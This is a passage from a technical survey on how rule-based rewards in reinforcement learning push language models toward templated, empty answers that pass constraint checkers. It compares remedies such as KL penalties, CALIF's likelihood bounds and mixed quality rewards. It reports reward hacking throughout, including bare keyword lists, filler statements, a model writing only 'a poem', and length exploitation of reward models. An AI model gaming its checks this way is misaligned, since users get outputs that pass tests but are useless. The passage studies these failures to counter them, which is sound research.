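The plain sum keeps 0.83 of the checker gain and recovers 0.79 of the quality loss. Gating keeps 1.08 times the gain but recovers only 0.68 of the loss. Both produce the same mix of passing essays, but the plain sum still rewards sound essays that fail the checker, while gating nearly eliminates them. A user who cares more about what an essay says about the Tang dynasty than about whether it includes the eighth "war" might prefer the plain sum. The exact figures depend on the invented inputs, but with non-negative scores and the same β, gating never gives a lower pass rate than the plain sum.

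The formula assumes that training finds every answer worth rewarding. If the weak starter writes a substantive pass 4% of the time, a group of 16 outputs contains none in 52% of cases. In those groups, the quality score can promote nothing better than a passing template, except under a plain sum, where it can promote failing essays. Gating also provides no training signal when the whole group fails, because every reward is zero. The published experiments combine the two rewards in several ways, some of which fit neither formula exactly.

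### When the quality score is wrong

These predictions also assume an accurate scorer. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the score as true quality plus an error. They show that whether a KL penalty can contain the damage from this error depends on how often the error is extremely large. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

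If the error is so heavy-tailed that the scores of the reference model's outputs are also heavy-tailed, with a finite average, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. One such policy raises the probability of outputs scoring above a very high threshold $t$ to $c/t$. These outputs add about $c$ to the average score however large $t$ is, but the divergence needed to produce them shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows. The policy behaves like the reference model nearly all the time and occasionally produces an output whose score far exceeds its true quality. If true quality is light-tailed, its average ends up no better than before training.

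The opposite result requires more assumptions. If error and true quality are both light-tailed and independent, and true quality has no upper limit, then true quality at the optimum grows without bound as β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice. They also warn that even a scorer that is right on average will give its highest scores to mediocre outputs if it is noisier on those than on good ones.

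The heavy-tailed result cannot apply to a pass/fail reward, which never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded reward prevents this failure. The result matters for an unbounded preference score. They sampled the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 while adding over 13 nats of KL divergence. These findings are reassuring for those two models, though the search did not cover all possible outputs.

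Bounding a scorer's output does not make the scorer accurate. The model behind the "Early morning..." openings in LongWriter-Zero consistently gave them higher scores, and limiting those scores to between 0 and 1 would not have changed that. If the scorer rated templates and substantive answers equally, four fifths of the weak starter's passes would still be templated, and the share would rise if it rated templates higher.

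### Rewarding variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also find that, at any β, passing outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. The title of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, seems to contradict this, since mode collapse is the loss of all but one or a few kinds of output. Their objection is that keeping these probabilities leaves a rare kind of good answer rare relative to the common kind, so the optimum has little variety if the reference model's passing answers have little. With equal rewards, the optimum inherits this narrowness from the reference model and doesn't add to it.

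When rewards are unequal, the formula makes the odds between two solutions grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards, so a small β puts nearly all the probability on one solution. At β = 0.001 and $w = 1$, a quality advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The model would almost never write the lower-scoring of two such essays, even if no reader could tell which was better. An accurate quality score can therefore still produce a new template when β is tiny.

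Their remedy changes the reward so that good outputs become equally likely at the optimum. Two outputs have equal probability when

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}.$$

If the reference model writes one passing answer 4% of the time and another 16%, the rarer one needs an extra reward of $0.5 \times \log 4$, or about 0.69, to become equally likely at β = 0.5. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety without loss of quality in language models and in models that design molecules. The method still needs a way to tell which outputs are good, because if passing the check is the only test, it raises the probability of a rare template as much as that of an equally rare essay.

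Another countermeasure is to change the direction of the divergence. Dymetman favours training the model to minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the filtered model, which penalises the model for omitting passing answers. GX-Chen and colleagues find that swapping $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the usual penalty does not reliably preserve variety. These findings are compatible because Dymetman changes the training target, while the swap keeps the reward and changes only the penalty.

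A diversity bonus goes outside the formula altogether. The derivation requires each output to have a fixed reward, but the bonus for an unusual answer depends on how often the model now writes answers like it. The optimum therefore appears on both sides of the equation:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_\pi(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose, for example, that a model has two kinds of passing answer, in the ratio 80 to 20, and that each earns a bonus equal to half the other kind's share of passes. At β = 0.25, if each update treats the current bonus as fixed, the shares settle at about 67 to 33. The rarer kind's bonus shrinks as its share grows. With more complicated measures of variety, the shares may settle at any of several points or not settle at all, so theory gives no general prediction of the pass rate.

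*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a reward of this kind, dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. The paper attributes collapse to the usual practice of maximising average reward. A KL penalty counteracts the resulting pressure towards collapse but doesn't remove it. Under the divided reward, outcomes become likely in proportion to their original reward, so the penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

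Variety has no value by itself. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that random tokens are as varied as text can be, but useless. A diversity bonus should therefore go only to outputs that pass a test of quality, and the rule-based check alone is a poor test because empty answers can pass it.

### Penalising repetition

A penalty for phrases repeated within one output is easier to analyse, because it depends only on that output. It works like a negative quality score, so the original formula applies. With a penalty of 0.5 and β = 0.25, the odds of a repetitive pass relative to other passes fall by a factor of $e^2$. If all of the weak starter's templates were repetitive, the substantive share of its passes would again rise from 20% to 65%. The penalty must stay below 1, or a repetitive pass will receive no more reward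 than a failure.

But if only half of those templates repeat phrases and the rest are minimal answers like "config", the repetitive ones drop from 40% of passes to 8%, and the substantive share rises from 20% to just 31%. Most of the probability the repetitive templates lose goes to the minimal answers, which grow from 40% to 61%.

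## Experiments that keep the model close to its starting point

Yoon and colleagues tested the KL penalty directly by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with seven values of the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0 to 0.05, and keeping everything else the same. They measured each trained model's checker score on IFBench and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate its answers from 1 to 10.

At their usual setting of β = 0.001, training raised the checker score from 22.22 to 41.44 and lowered quality from 3.98 to 2.16. At β = 0.05, quality stayed at 3.98, but the checker score reached only 23.00.

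$$\text{checker gain kept} = \frac{23.00-22.22}{41.44-22.22} = 0.04 \qquad \text{quality loss recovered} = \frac{3.98-2.16}{3.98-2.16} = 1$$

On IFBench's 300 prompts, the remaining gain is two or three more passing answers. Lower values of β kept more of the gain but lowered quality, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that any value high enough to restore the original quality leaves little improvement. For this model, the penalty protected the writing mainly by stopping the model from learning to meet the constraints.

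At the mathematical optimum for β = 0.05 with a pass/fail reward, the odds of passing are $e^{20}$ times those of the reference model, or nearly 500 million times, so a model that reached it would pass almost every time. The actual run ended far short of that. It took small steps over four passes through the data, and IFBench uses different constraints from the training prompts, so the model may have learned more about the training constraints than its score shows. In practice, developers can't calculate a good β from the formula and have to try several values. This sweep covered only one model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the right value for a larger model could be quite different.

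### Anchoring answers to the request alone

A drawback of the KL penalty, at any value of β, is that it discourages every departure from the way the reference model answers the full prompt, constraints included. Qwen3-1.7B failed nearly 78% of the IFBench prompts before training, so it had to depart from its old answers to pass more of them. The penalty applies both to a change that fits the eighth "war" into an essay and to one that replaces the essay with a list.

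Yoon and colleagues designed an alternative called CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following). It uses the reference model to measure how plausible an answer is as a reply to the request with the constraints removed. In their Bayes' rule analysis, this is the term $\log p(y \mid x)$, which the rule-based reward omits.

1. Before training, the reference model writes two answers for each training prompt. It writes $y_0$ in reply to the request with its constraints, and $y_1$ in reply to the request alone.
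2. The reference model scores both answers as replies to the request alone. The score is the average log-probability of a token:

$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

3. The scores of $y_0$ and $y_1$, written $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, become the lower and upper bounds of an acceptable region for that prompt.
4. During training, each new answer $y$ gets a score $\ell$ in the same way. If $r$ is the share of constraints it meets, its reward is

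$$r_{\text{CALIF}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0,\\ r + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1, \text{ or if } r = 0. \end{cases}$$

The lower bound withholds the bonus α from answers that are less plausible replies than the one the model could already write under the same constraints. The upper bound removes all reward from answers that are more predictable than the model's ordinary reply, because such answers are often repetitive. If $\ell_0$ is larger than $\ell_1$, no answer to that prompt can earn the bonus. The main experiments set α to 0.1. CALIF needs no judge model, and it adds at most one extra scoring pass per answer because training with a KL penalty already keeps the reference model in memory.

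The four invented answers to the Tang dynasty prompt show how this changes an update. Suppose the three essays fall inside the region and the bare word list falls below it.

| Output | Rule-based reward | Advantage | CALIF reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: essay, both counts too low | 0 | −1.51 | 0 | −1.56 |
| B: essay, one count reached | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.6 | −0.17 |
| C: essay, both counts reached | 1 | +0.90 | 1.1 | +0.98 |
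| D: word list, both counts reached | 1 | +0.90 | 1 | +0.75 |

The update still reinforces the word list, but it reinforces the passing essay more. The bonus has a much larger effect when every output passes. In a group of two passing essays and two passing lists, the rule-based reward alone gives every output an advantage of zero. Under CALIF, the essays receive 1.1 and the lists 1.0. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1 for any positive α. This may be why all six values of α that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1, raised the checker score while preserving quality.

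### What CALIF kept and restored

Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with the rule-based reward in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and an 8B model from the Tulu 3 family.

| Average over five settings | Checker score | LLM-judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Rule-based reward | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

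CALIF kept 0.43 of the checker gain and recovered 1.05 of the quality loss, so average quality ended slightly above where it began. On Qwen3-1.7B alone, it kept 0.34 of the gain, about eight times as much as the KL penalty kept at the same quality. Some of the gain CALIF gave up was not worth having, since some answers that passed under the rule-based reward were as empty as "config".

The fairest comparison between the methods is on prompts where the model's answers passed both before and after training. On these, average quality fell by 1.26 points under the rule-based reward and rose by 0.01 under CALIF. The drop under the rule-based reward came with no gain on the checker, because the model already passed these prompts. This is direct evidence of drift among passing answers, which the mathematical optimum would have kept in their original proportions.

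On prompts where the answer failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points under the rule-based reward and by 0.28 under CALIF. This comparison is less even because the two methods learned to pass different sets of prompts. The rule-based run learned to pass more prompts, probably including harder ones that even a careful writer would answer less well.

GPT-5.6 Sol also compared the two methods' answers side by side, in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer it saw first. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons, lost 222 and tied 213. The same model supplied the ratings, so these results don't show whether people would agree.

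Three other benchmarks, AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, test requirements that a simple program can't check, such as whether an answer is useful. Across the five settings and nine measures, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the rule-based reward did so in only 14. The rule-based reward lowered the Tulu model's ComplexBench score for usefulness and factual accuracy from 58.89 to 49.99, while CALIF left it almost unchanged at 58.60. The rule-based reward beat CALIF in only four comparisons, all on format, the measure closest to the training constraints.

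CALIF also worked with β set to 0, so its benefit does not depend on the KL penalty. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the likelihood score covered only the final answer and left the reasoning almost free to change, so those results apply only to the final answer.

### When likelihood becomes the target

Yoon and colleagues tested an unbounded reward for plausibility on Qwen3-1.7B. They gave passing answers a bonus of $\alpha e^{\ell}$, which grows as an answer becomes more predictable. They also removed each of CALIF's bounds in turn. The last two columns below show the two ratios calculated from their figures.

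| Reward | Checker score | Quality | Average length (tokens) | Gain kept | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule-based | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 | 1 | 0 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 | 0.76 | −0.14 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 | 1.08 | 0 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

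The direct bonus produced long, repetitive answers that were worse than those from the rule-based reward alone. This was the run mentioned earlier, in which the share of distinct adjacent token pairs fell to 0.177, compared with 0.698 under CALIF. Yoon and colleagues call this failure likelihood inflation.

This happens because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average log-likelihood of −1.5. If the model adds 300 tokens that repeat earlier phrases, with an average of −0.1, the overall average rises to −0.45. The bonus nearly triples, although the added tokens contribute nothing new. In the actual run, the average also rose, from −1.50 to −0.68.

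Removing the lower bound brought back the short answers of the rule-based run. Every passing answer below the upper bound then earned the bonus, so the bonus no longer favoured an essay over a word list. Removing the upper bound did less damage, but answers became longer and their quality fell by about half a point. The lower bound guards against terse answers that hardly address the request, and the upper bound against predictable padding.

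Each bound comes from a single sampled answer, which could make the region unreliable. To test this, Yoon and colleagues sampled eight answers of each kind, calculated confidence intervals for the two averages, and used the intervals to set a narrower and a wider region. Quality was 4.04 with the narrower region and 4.00 with the wider one. The wider region kept 0.44 of the checker gain, the same as CALIF without an upper bound, but avoided that version's loss of quality.

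An example from the same model shows how a template can begin in the reference model. A user asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. Before training, the model gave a sound but repetitive explanation and finished with the statement that every sentence ends with an emoji. After training on the rule-based reward, it gave only one sentence of explanation but kept the filler statement at the end.

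The model trained with CALIF left the statement out of its answer to this prompt and received a 7, compared with 5 before training and 2 after the rule-based run. But the method would not reliably remove a habit like this, because it scores each answer separately, by how plausible the answer is under the reference model. An opening that the reference model uses constantly could therefore receive the bonus every time.

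### Stock openings in anchored poems

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, trained models to write poems with and without a KL penalty, and their results show an anchor preserving stock phrasing. Their reward, called CoVO, combines value and originality. For a request $x$ and a poem $y$, it is roughly

$$s(x,y) = \log p(x \mid y) - \log p(y \mid x),$$

where a frozen copy of the starting model supplies both probabilities. A poem scores well on the first term if the model could guess the request from reading it, and on the second if the model would have been unlikely to write it. (The full version averages over tokens and compares each token with the most probable alternative.) This is not a rule-based reward, and its originality term favours the low likelihood that costs an answer its bonus under CALIF. The results therefore show how a KL penalty affects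 stock phrasing, but they don't measure how much checker gain it keeps.

The models wrote poems in a requested tone and style, such as a dark haiku or a happy limerick. Franceschelli and Musolesi scored how well the poems followed the rules of their form and compared them with about 84,000 existing poems to detect copying. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on the kinds of request used in training.

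| | Score for required line structure | Longest passage shared with an existing poem (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.360 | 149 |
| CoVO, β = 0 | 0.080 | 8 |
| CoVO, β = 0.05 | 0.300 | 16 |

Without the penalty, the model stopped copying but also largely stopped following poetic forms. It sometimes exploited the reward, once by writing only "a poem", which earned one of the highest scores. With the penalty, it kept most of its ability to follow a form and rarely copied or repeated itself. Its originality, as measured by copying, was only slightly lower than without the penalty.

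The penalty also preserved the conventional limerick opening, "There once was a man". Only one of the 25 limericks from the run without the penalty began similarly, with "There was an old dog", while many more did in the run with it. Franceschelli and Musolesi treat this as faithfulness to the style, which is reasonable for a reader who wants one traditional limerick, but someone who asks for 25 would probably find the opening formulaic. The KL penalty is the same for departing from a useful convention as for departing from an overused one.

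They found a similar trade-off on NoveltyBench, which measures how many of a model's ten answers to the same prompt are distinct. Its quality score comes from a learned reward model, and an answer that duplicates an earlier one scores zero.

| Llama 3.2 3B | Distinct answers out of 10 | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.31 | 3.90 |
| CoVO, β = 0 | 8.71 | 3.89 |
| CoVO, β = 0.05 | 7.13 | 4.88 |

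Without the penalty, the number of distinct answers doubled but the quality score did not rise, so the distinct answers were probably worse on average. Adding the penalty reduced variety somewhat and raised the quality score by about a point. For a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, the penalty slightly lowered both variety and the quality score, but the differences were small enough to be noise. Much of the added variety was in sentence structure, with the trained models using several templates for a prompt where the starting models had used one or two.

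Franceschelli and Musolesi also trained a mathematics model on a rule-based reward for correct answers, with and without the KL penalty. The two versions' accuracy differed by 0.1 percentage points on one test set and 0.37 on the other. Training had changed neither version's accuracy much, so the penalty had little change to limit.

### When only the penalty produces an update

When every output for a prompt earns the same reward, a KL penalty can still change the model. Wang and colleagues argue that these updates help cause template collapse, in which a model's reasoning looks varied but no longer depends on the prompt.

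They sorted training prompts into six groups by how much the rewards varied between outputs to the same prompt. The part of the update that came from the reward grew with this variation. The part that came from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, was about the same size in every group. A short proof explains the first pattern. If advantages are rewards minus their mean, the size of the reward's contribution $g_{\text{task}}$ to the update for prompt $x$ satisfies

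$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert \le C\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R \mid x)},$$

where $R$ is the reward and $C$ depends on how sensitive the output probabilities are to the model's weights. With little variation in reward, the other terms dominate. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation weakens this limit when the variation is small but not zero, because it scales up even trivial differences in reward.

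They remedy this by leaving such prompts out of the update. At each step, the method ranks prompts by the variance of their rewards and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, often 90%. With PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, this raised a 3B model's success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9%. Its average over four tasks rose from 67.6% to 74.5%. With GRPO, the average gain was a smaller 3.7 points, and performance fell by 3 points on one of the four tasks.

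The filtering improves performance in most of Wang and colleagues' settings, but the evidence that the KL penalty causes templates is weaker. The penalty pulls the model toward the reference model's answer to each prompt, and those answers depend on the prompt. This conflicts with their description of the penalty as pushing every output in the same way regardless of the prompt. They note in their appendix that if a model is close to its reference in KL terms, its outputs should, in principle, depend on the prompt about as much as the reference's do. An entropy bonus fits their description better because it rewards variety of any kind.

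Their experiments also give no evidence that the penalty causes the collapse. If it erased the link between prompt and reasoning, a stronger penalty should weaken that link. The main text reports that changing the penalty's strength barely changed their measure of dependence on the prompt. The appendix doesn't fully agree with this. It reports that the measure stayed stable in runs with KL regularisation but fell sharply in the baseline.

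In another experiment, Wang and colleagues ranked the prompts by reward variance and trained a separate model on each quarter. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and dependence on the prompt fell at each step. But a model learns less from prompts with little variation in reward whether or not there is a KL penalty, so this doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Higher success also didn't always come with greater dependence on the prompt. When they kept all the prompts but used only the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs for each, the success rate rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while dependence on the prompt fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

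The relation between reward variation and update size holds for any text, including finished prose, and in IF-RLVR many groups will contain only passes or only failures. Filtering out these groups may not improve the writing. When every output passes, only the KL penalty pulls the model back toward its earlier style, and filtering would remove that pull. CALIF instead creates a difference in reward between the answers in these groups. A direct comparison of the two approaches on constrained writing would be useful.

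The test for template collapse, which measures whether an output reveals which prompt it came from, would also need changes to be reliable for constrained answers. The flower-shop answer consisted only of the required words, so it would reveal its prompt almost perfectly and pass the test, even though it was useless. Removing the required words first could allow the test to detect a shared opening or line of argument.

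### Does staying readable have to cost reward?

Both the KL penalty and CALIF lost some of the checker gain. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that some loss is unavoidable. They study language drift, in which a model's reasoning becomes nonstandard or unreadable when the reward depends only on its final answer. They exclude failures such as endless repetition, so language drift is a different problem from templated drift, though both may be possible because the reward doesn't depend on wording.

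They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as its average KL divergence from human language,

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\right],$$

where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the (unknown) distribution of human reasoning and answers. They prove that training on a rule-based reward places no upper limit on this drift, because the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answers correct. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does place a limit on it. The same argument applies to constrained prose, since a checker that counts "war" and "peace" leaves most of an essay as free to change as a reasoning trace.

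Their final theorem shows that any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. The proof has little to do with readability, so the result is less discouraging for anchors than it sounds. People sometimes give wrong answers, so $P_{\text{human}}$ assigns them some probability. A model that never gives a wrong answer has infinite drift by this definition, even if it writes ordinary prose.

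A calculation shows how small the cost can be. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time. A model could use exactly the same mix of human wording within its correct answers, and within its wrong ones, but be correct 99% of the time. Its drift would be only

$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.99} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.01} \approx 0.43 \text{ nats}.$$

At 99.9% correct, the drift would be about 0.88 nats, so a limit of one nat would rule out very little reward in this example. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers and that they have not established how steep the trade-off is in practice. They reply that if a model writes the reasoning people use to reach a wrong answer and then gives the right one, the meaning of that reasoning has changed. This argument is somewhat convincing for problems that people can hardly solve, but it matters less for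 word counts and keywords, which people can usually fit into normal prose.

The experiments test when drift appears. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on grade-school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times with a rule-based reward and five times by having it imitate worked solutions. To measure readability, they showed part of a model's reasoning to other language models and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. These other models did not see the question, so they had to rely on the reasoning.

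For Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, reasoning from the rule-based runs was harder to follow than that from the imitation runs, but for Qwen2.5 1.5B there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer instead of inventing another question. Llama and Gemma started with very low accuracy and had to learn new behaviour.

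The models also differed in final accuracy under the rule-based reward, with Qwen reaching 79%, Llama 23% and Gemma 12%. Confused reasoning is hard to follow in any style, so Sullivan and Koller partly controlled for accuracy by also comparing runs where it was similar, and the pattern remained. But three models and one dataset are too few to separate the effect of the task's novelty from other differences between the model families. The imitation runs also had an advantage in readability because they learned from human solutions. The comparison does not show how much less readable a model became during training.

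If the explanation is right, a better starting model should drift less because it needs to invent less. The theoretical examples with weak and strong starting models suggest something similar, and CALIF depends on a reference model that already answers the request well. In constrained writing, developers could test this by first training a model on good answers that meet the constraints and then applying the rule-based reward. Sullivan and Koller tested no remedy, and they give no experimental support for their theorem about the drawback of limiting drift.

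Separate runs of the same model did drift in different directions. Llama and Gemma models trained on the rule-based reward were worse at following each other's reasoning than models trained by imitation, even though they had the same starting weights and training data. If formulaic habits in finished prose vary between runs in the same way, a list of overused phrases compiled from one run would miss many of those in the next.

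## Experiments that add a learned measure of quality

CALIF protects quality indirectly, by measuring how plausible an answer is as a reply to the request. A more direct approach has another model score each answer's quality and combines that score with the checker's. The experiments differ mainly in the source of the quality score and its weight relative to the checker's.

### A preference reward with a threshold

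Pyatkin and colleagues tested this on the 8B Tulu 3 model, starting from the checkpoint after its DPO stage. They scored each answer with an open preference reward model as well as the checker. If $V$ is the checker's reward and $S$ is the preference score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7,\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

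The threshold was set at 7 because that is close to the average score the reward model gives over a large set of answers. The reward is gated, meaning an answer must meet at least one constraint before its quality counts. The threshold limits the harm from extreme errors in the preference score, because an answer that scores 20 gets no more reward than one that scores 8.

Suppose the reward model scores the three Tang dynasty essays above 7 and the bare word list below 7. Let $V$ be the share of constraints met.

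| Output | Rule-based reward | Advantage | Mixed reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: essay, both counts too low | 0 | −1.51 | 0 | −1.26 |
| B: essay, one count reached | 0.5 | −0.30 | 1.5 | +0.63 |
| C: essay, both counts reached | 1 | +0.90 | 2 | +1.26 |
| D: word list, both counts reached | 1 | +0.90 | 0.5 | −0.63 |

CALIF reinforced the word list almost as much as the passing essay, whereas the new reward makes the list less likely. But the new reward also reinforces essay B, which misses one of the counts. Crossing the quality threshold adds 1.5 to the reward, more than the range of the checker's reward. A good answer that meets one constraint out of five earns 1.2, while a poor answer that meets all five earns 0.5. A poor answer that meets only one earns −0.3, which is less than it would earn by meeting none. The balance between quality and constraints depends on the scale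 of $V$. Pyatkin and colleagues' general formula allows a separate weight for each constraint, and larger weights would increase the checker's influence.

The model's scores were as follows.

| Tulu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rule-based reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Mixed reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

There are two checker gains to compare, one for each benchmark.

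$$\text{gain kept (IFEval)} = \frac{86.1-81.1}{92.2-81.1} = 0.45 \qquad \text{gain kept (IFBench)} = \frac{30-25.5}{44.6-25.5} = 0.24$$

$$\text{quality loss recovered (AlpacaEval)} = \frac{31.6-21.3}{33.5-21.3} = 0.84$$

The mixed reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval but lost more than half of the gain on the checks. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the mixed model as slightly worse at following instructions. That understates the difference on IFBench, where the constraints are new to the model and it scored 14.6 points lower.

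However, the two runs may have had different amounts of training. The mixed result comes from 1,100 steps with 8 answers per prompt, while the paper's general setup used about 2,000 steps with 16 answers per prompt. A shorter run would probably gain less on the checks and lose less quality under any reward, as the earlier version of Olmo 3's Think 32B model did.

Another run in the same paper makes it harder to estimate how much the preference reward reduces constraint-following. It started from the same Tulu 3 checkpoint and used only the checker, but it scored 89.65 on IFEval and just 30.6 on IFBench under strict scoring, almost the same as the mixed run's IFBench score. Compared with this run, adding the preference reward barely lowered the score on unfamiliar constraints, although the scoring may differ and there is no AlpacaEval result to compare. A checker-only run of 1,100 steps with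 otherwise identical settings would give a much better estimate of both ratios.

The 0.84 is also weak evidence about answers to constrained requests, which are rare in AlpacaEval. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts, showing it each prompt with the constraints removed. It rated the original model's answers higher than those of the model trained on rule-based rewards. The same test on the mixed model would show whether the preference reward had improved the answers most at risk of becoming word lists.

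### A penalty that changes with each group

Under the threshold reward, an answer can break a constraint and still have a positive advantage. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rules this out with a reward for creative writing that subtracts a penalty δ from the quality score of every output that breaks a constraint. It sets δ separately for each group of outputs.

Let a group contain $n$ outputs with quality scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$, of which $k$ break a constraint. After the penalty, the group's mean is $(\sum r_i - k\delta)/n$. Even the best of the violating outputs, with score $r^{\text{vio}}_{\max}$, must end up at least a margin γ below that mean:

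$$r^{\text{vio}}_{\max} - \delta \le \frac{\sum_i r_i - k\delta}{n} - \gamma, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{n\,r^{\text{vio}}_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}.$$

In the paper's example, three outputs score 8, 8 and 3, and the second breaks a constraint. With γ = 1, the penalty is $(24 + 3 - 19)/2 = 4$. The second output's reward drops to 4 and the mean drops from 6.33 to 5, so only the first output has a positive advantage. The third output meets the constraints but is poor, and its reward is lower than that of the output that breaks one. The method can therefore discourage an empty answer that meets the constraints, as long as that answer gets a low quality score and the group contains a better output that also meets them.

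If a template is the only passing output, the quality score has no influence. Suppose 15 outputs in a group of 16 score 8 but break a constraint, and one template scores 1 and passes. With γ = 0.5, the value Liao and colleagues generally use, the penalty is 15. The violating outputs fall to −7 and the template gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as it would get from a pass/fail reward alone. The weak starter from the theoretical examples would often have this problem. When every output in a group fails, the method drops the group from training.

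The quality score comes from a reward model trained on 200,000 human choices between pairs of answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model, checks the constraints by turning them into a checklist and judging each item. An output fails if it misses any item. These experiments therefore show how a learned quality score combines with a learned check, which may be wrong, rather than with a check done by a program.

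Liao and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-32B using four benchmarks. In WritingBench, Claude 4 Sonnet rates answers against criteria written for each prompt. WriteEval measures how often Claude 4 Opus prefers an answer to a strong reference that human experts picked from six leading models' attempts. ComplexBench tests combinations of requirements through separate scoring questions. Only IFEval relies entirely on programmatic checks.

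| Qwen2.5-32B | IFEval (%) | ComplexBench (%) | WritingBench | WriteEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.36 | 74.78 | 6.14 | 3.93 |
| Writing reward only | 80.41 | 68.42 | 7.05 | 7.95 |
| Verification only | 82.77 | 83.94 | 5.73 | 1.24 |
| Linear weighting | 84.04 | 73.91 | 7.13 | 6.40 |
| RLMR | 86.65 | 79.04 | 7.93 | 11.56 |

Training on verification alone made the writing worse. It raised the ComplexBench score by 9 points but slightly lowered the IFEval score, so IFEval has no gain for a mixture to keep, and the share kept is undefined there. On ComplexBench, RLMR kept 0.47 of the gain. Linear weighting, which averages the verification and quality scores after rescaling both to between 0 and 1, ended just below the starting score. Both mixtures raised the writing scores well above their original level.

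The writing reward alone had the opposite effect, improving writing scores but worsening compliance. It also produced the highest scores from its own reward model during training, as answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. Liao and colleagues treat this as exploitation of the reward model, and the extra length would make word limits harder to meet. The preprint gives two WritingBench scores for this model, 6.35 in the text and 7.05 in the table, while the version published at the AAAI conference gives 7.05 in both places. If 6.35 were right, the writing reward alone would have improved quality only slightly, and the advantage of combining it with verification would look much larger.

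RLMR's results also depend on filtering, which discards groups whose outputs all score very high, all score very low or all break a constraint, and samples new prompts to replace them. Without filtering, RLMR scored 7.34 on WritingBench and 87.14 on IFEval. If the linear weighting run also had no filtering, the changing penalty accounts for only 0.21 of RLMR's 0.80-point lead on WritingBench, but for all of its lead on IFEval, where filtering slightly lowered the score.

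RLMR also beat linear weighting in 11 of 12 comparisons on three other models. The exception was ComplexBench on an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where RLMR scored 52.35% and linear weighting scored 53.91%. These scores all come from language model judges or programs that check constraints, though Liao and colleagues also had experts rate a sample of the answers.

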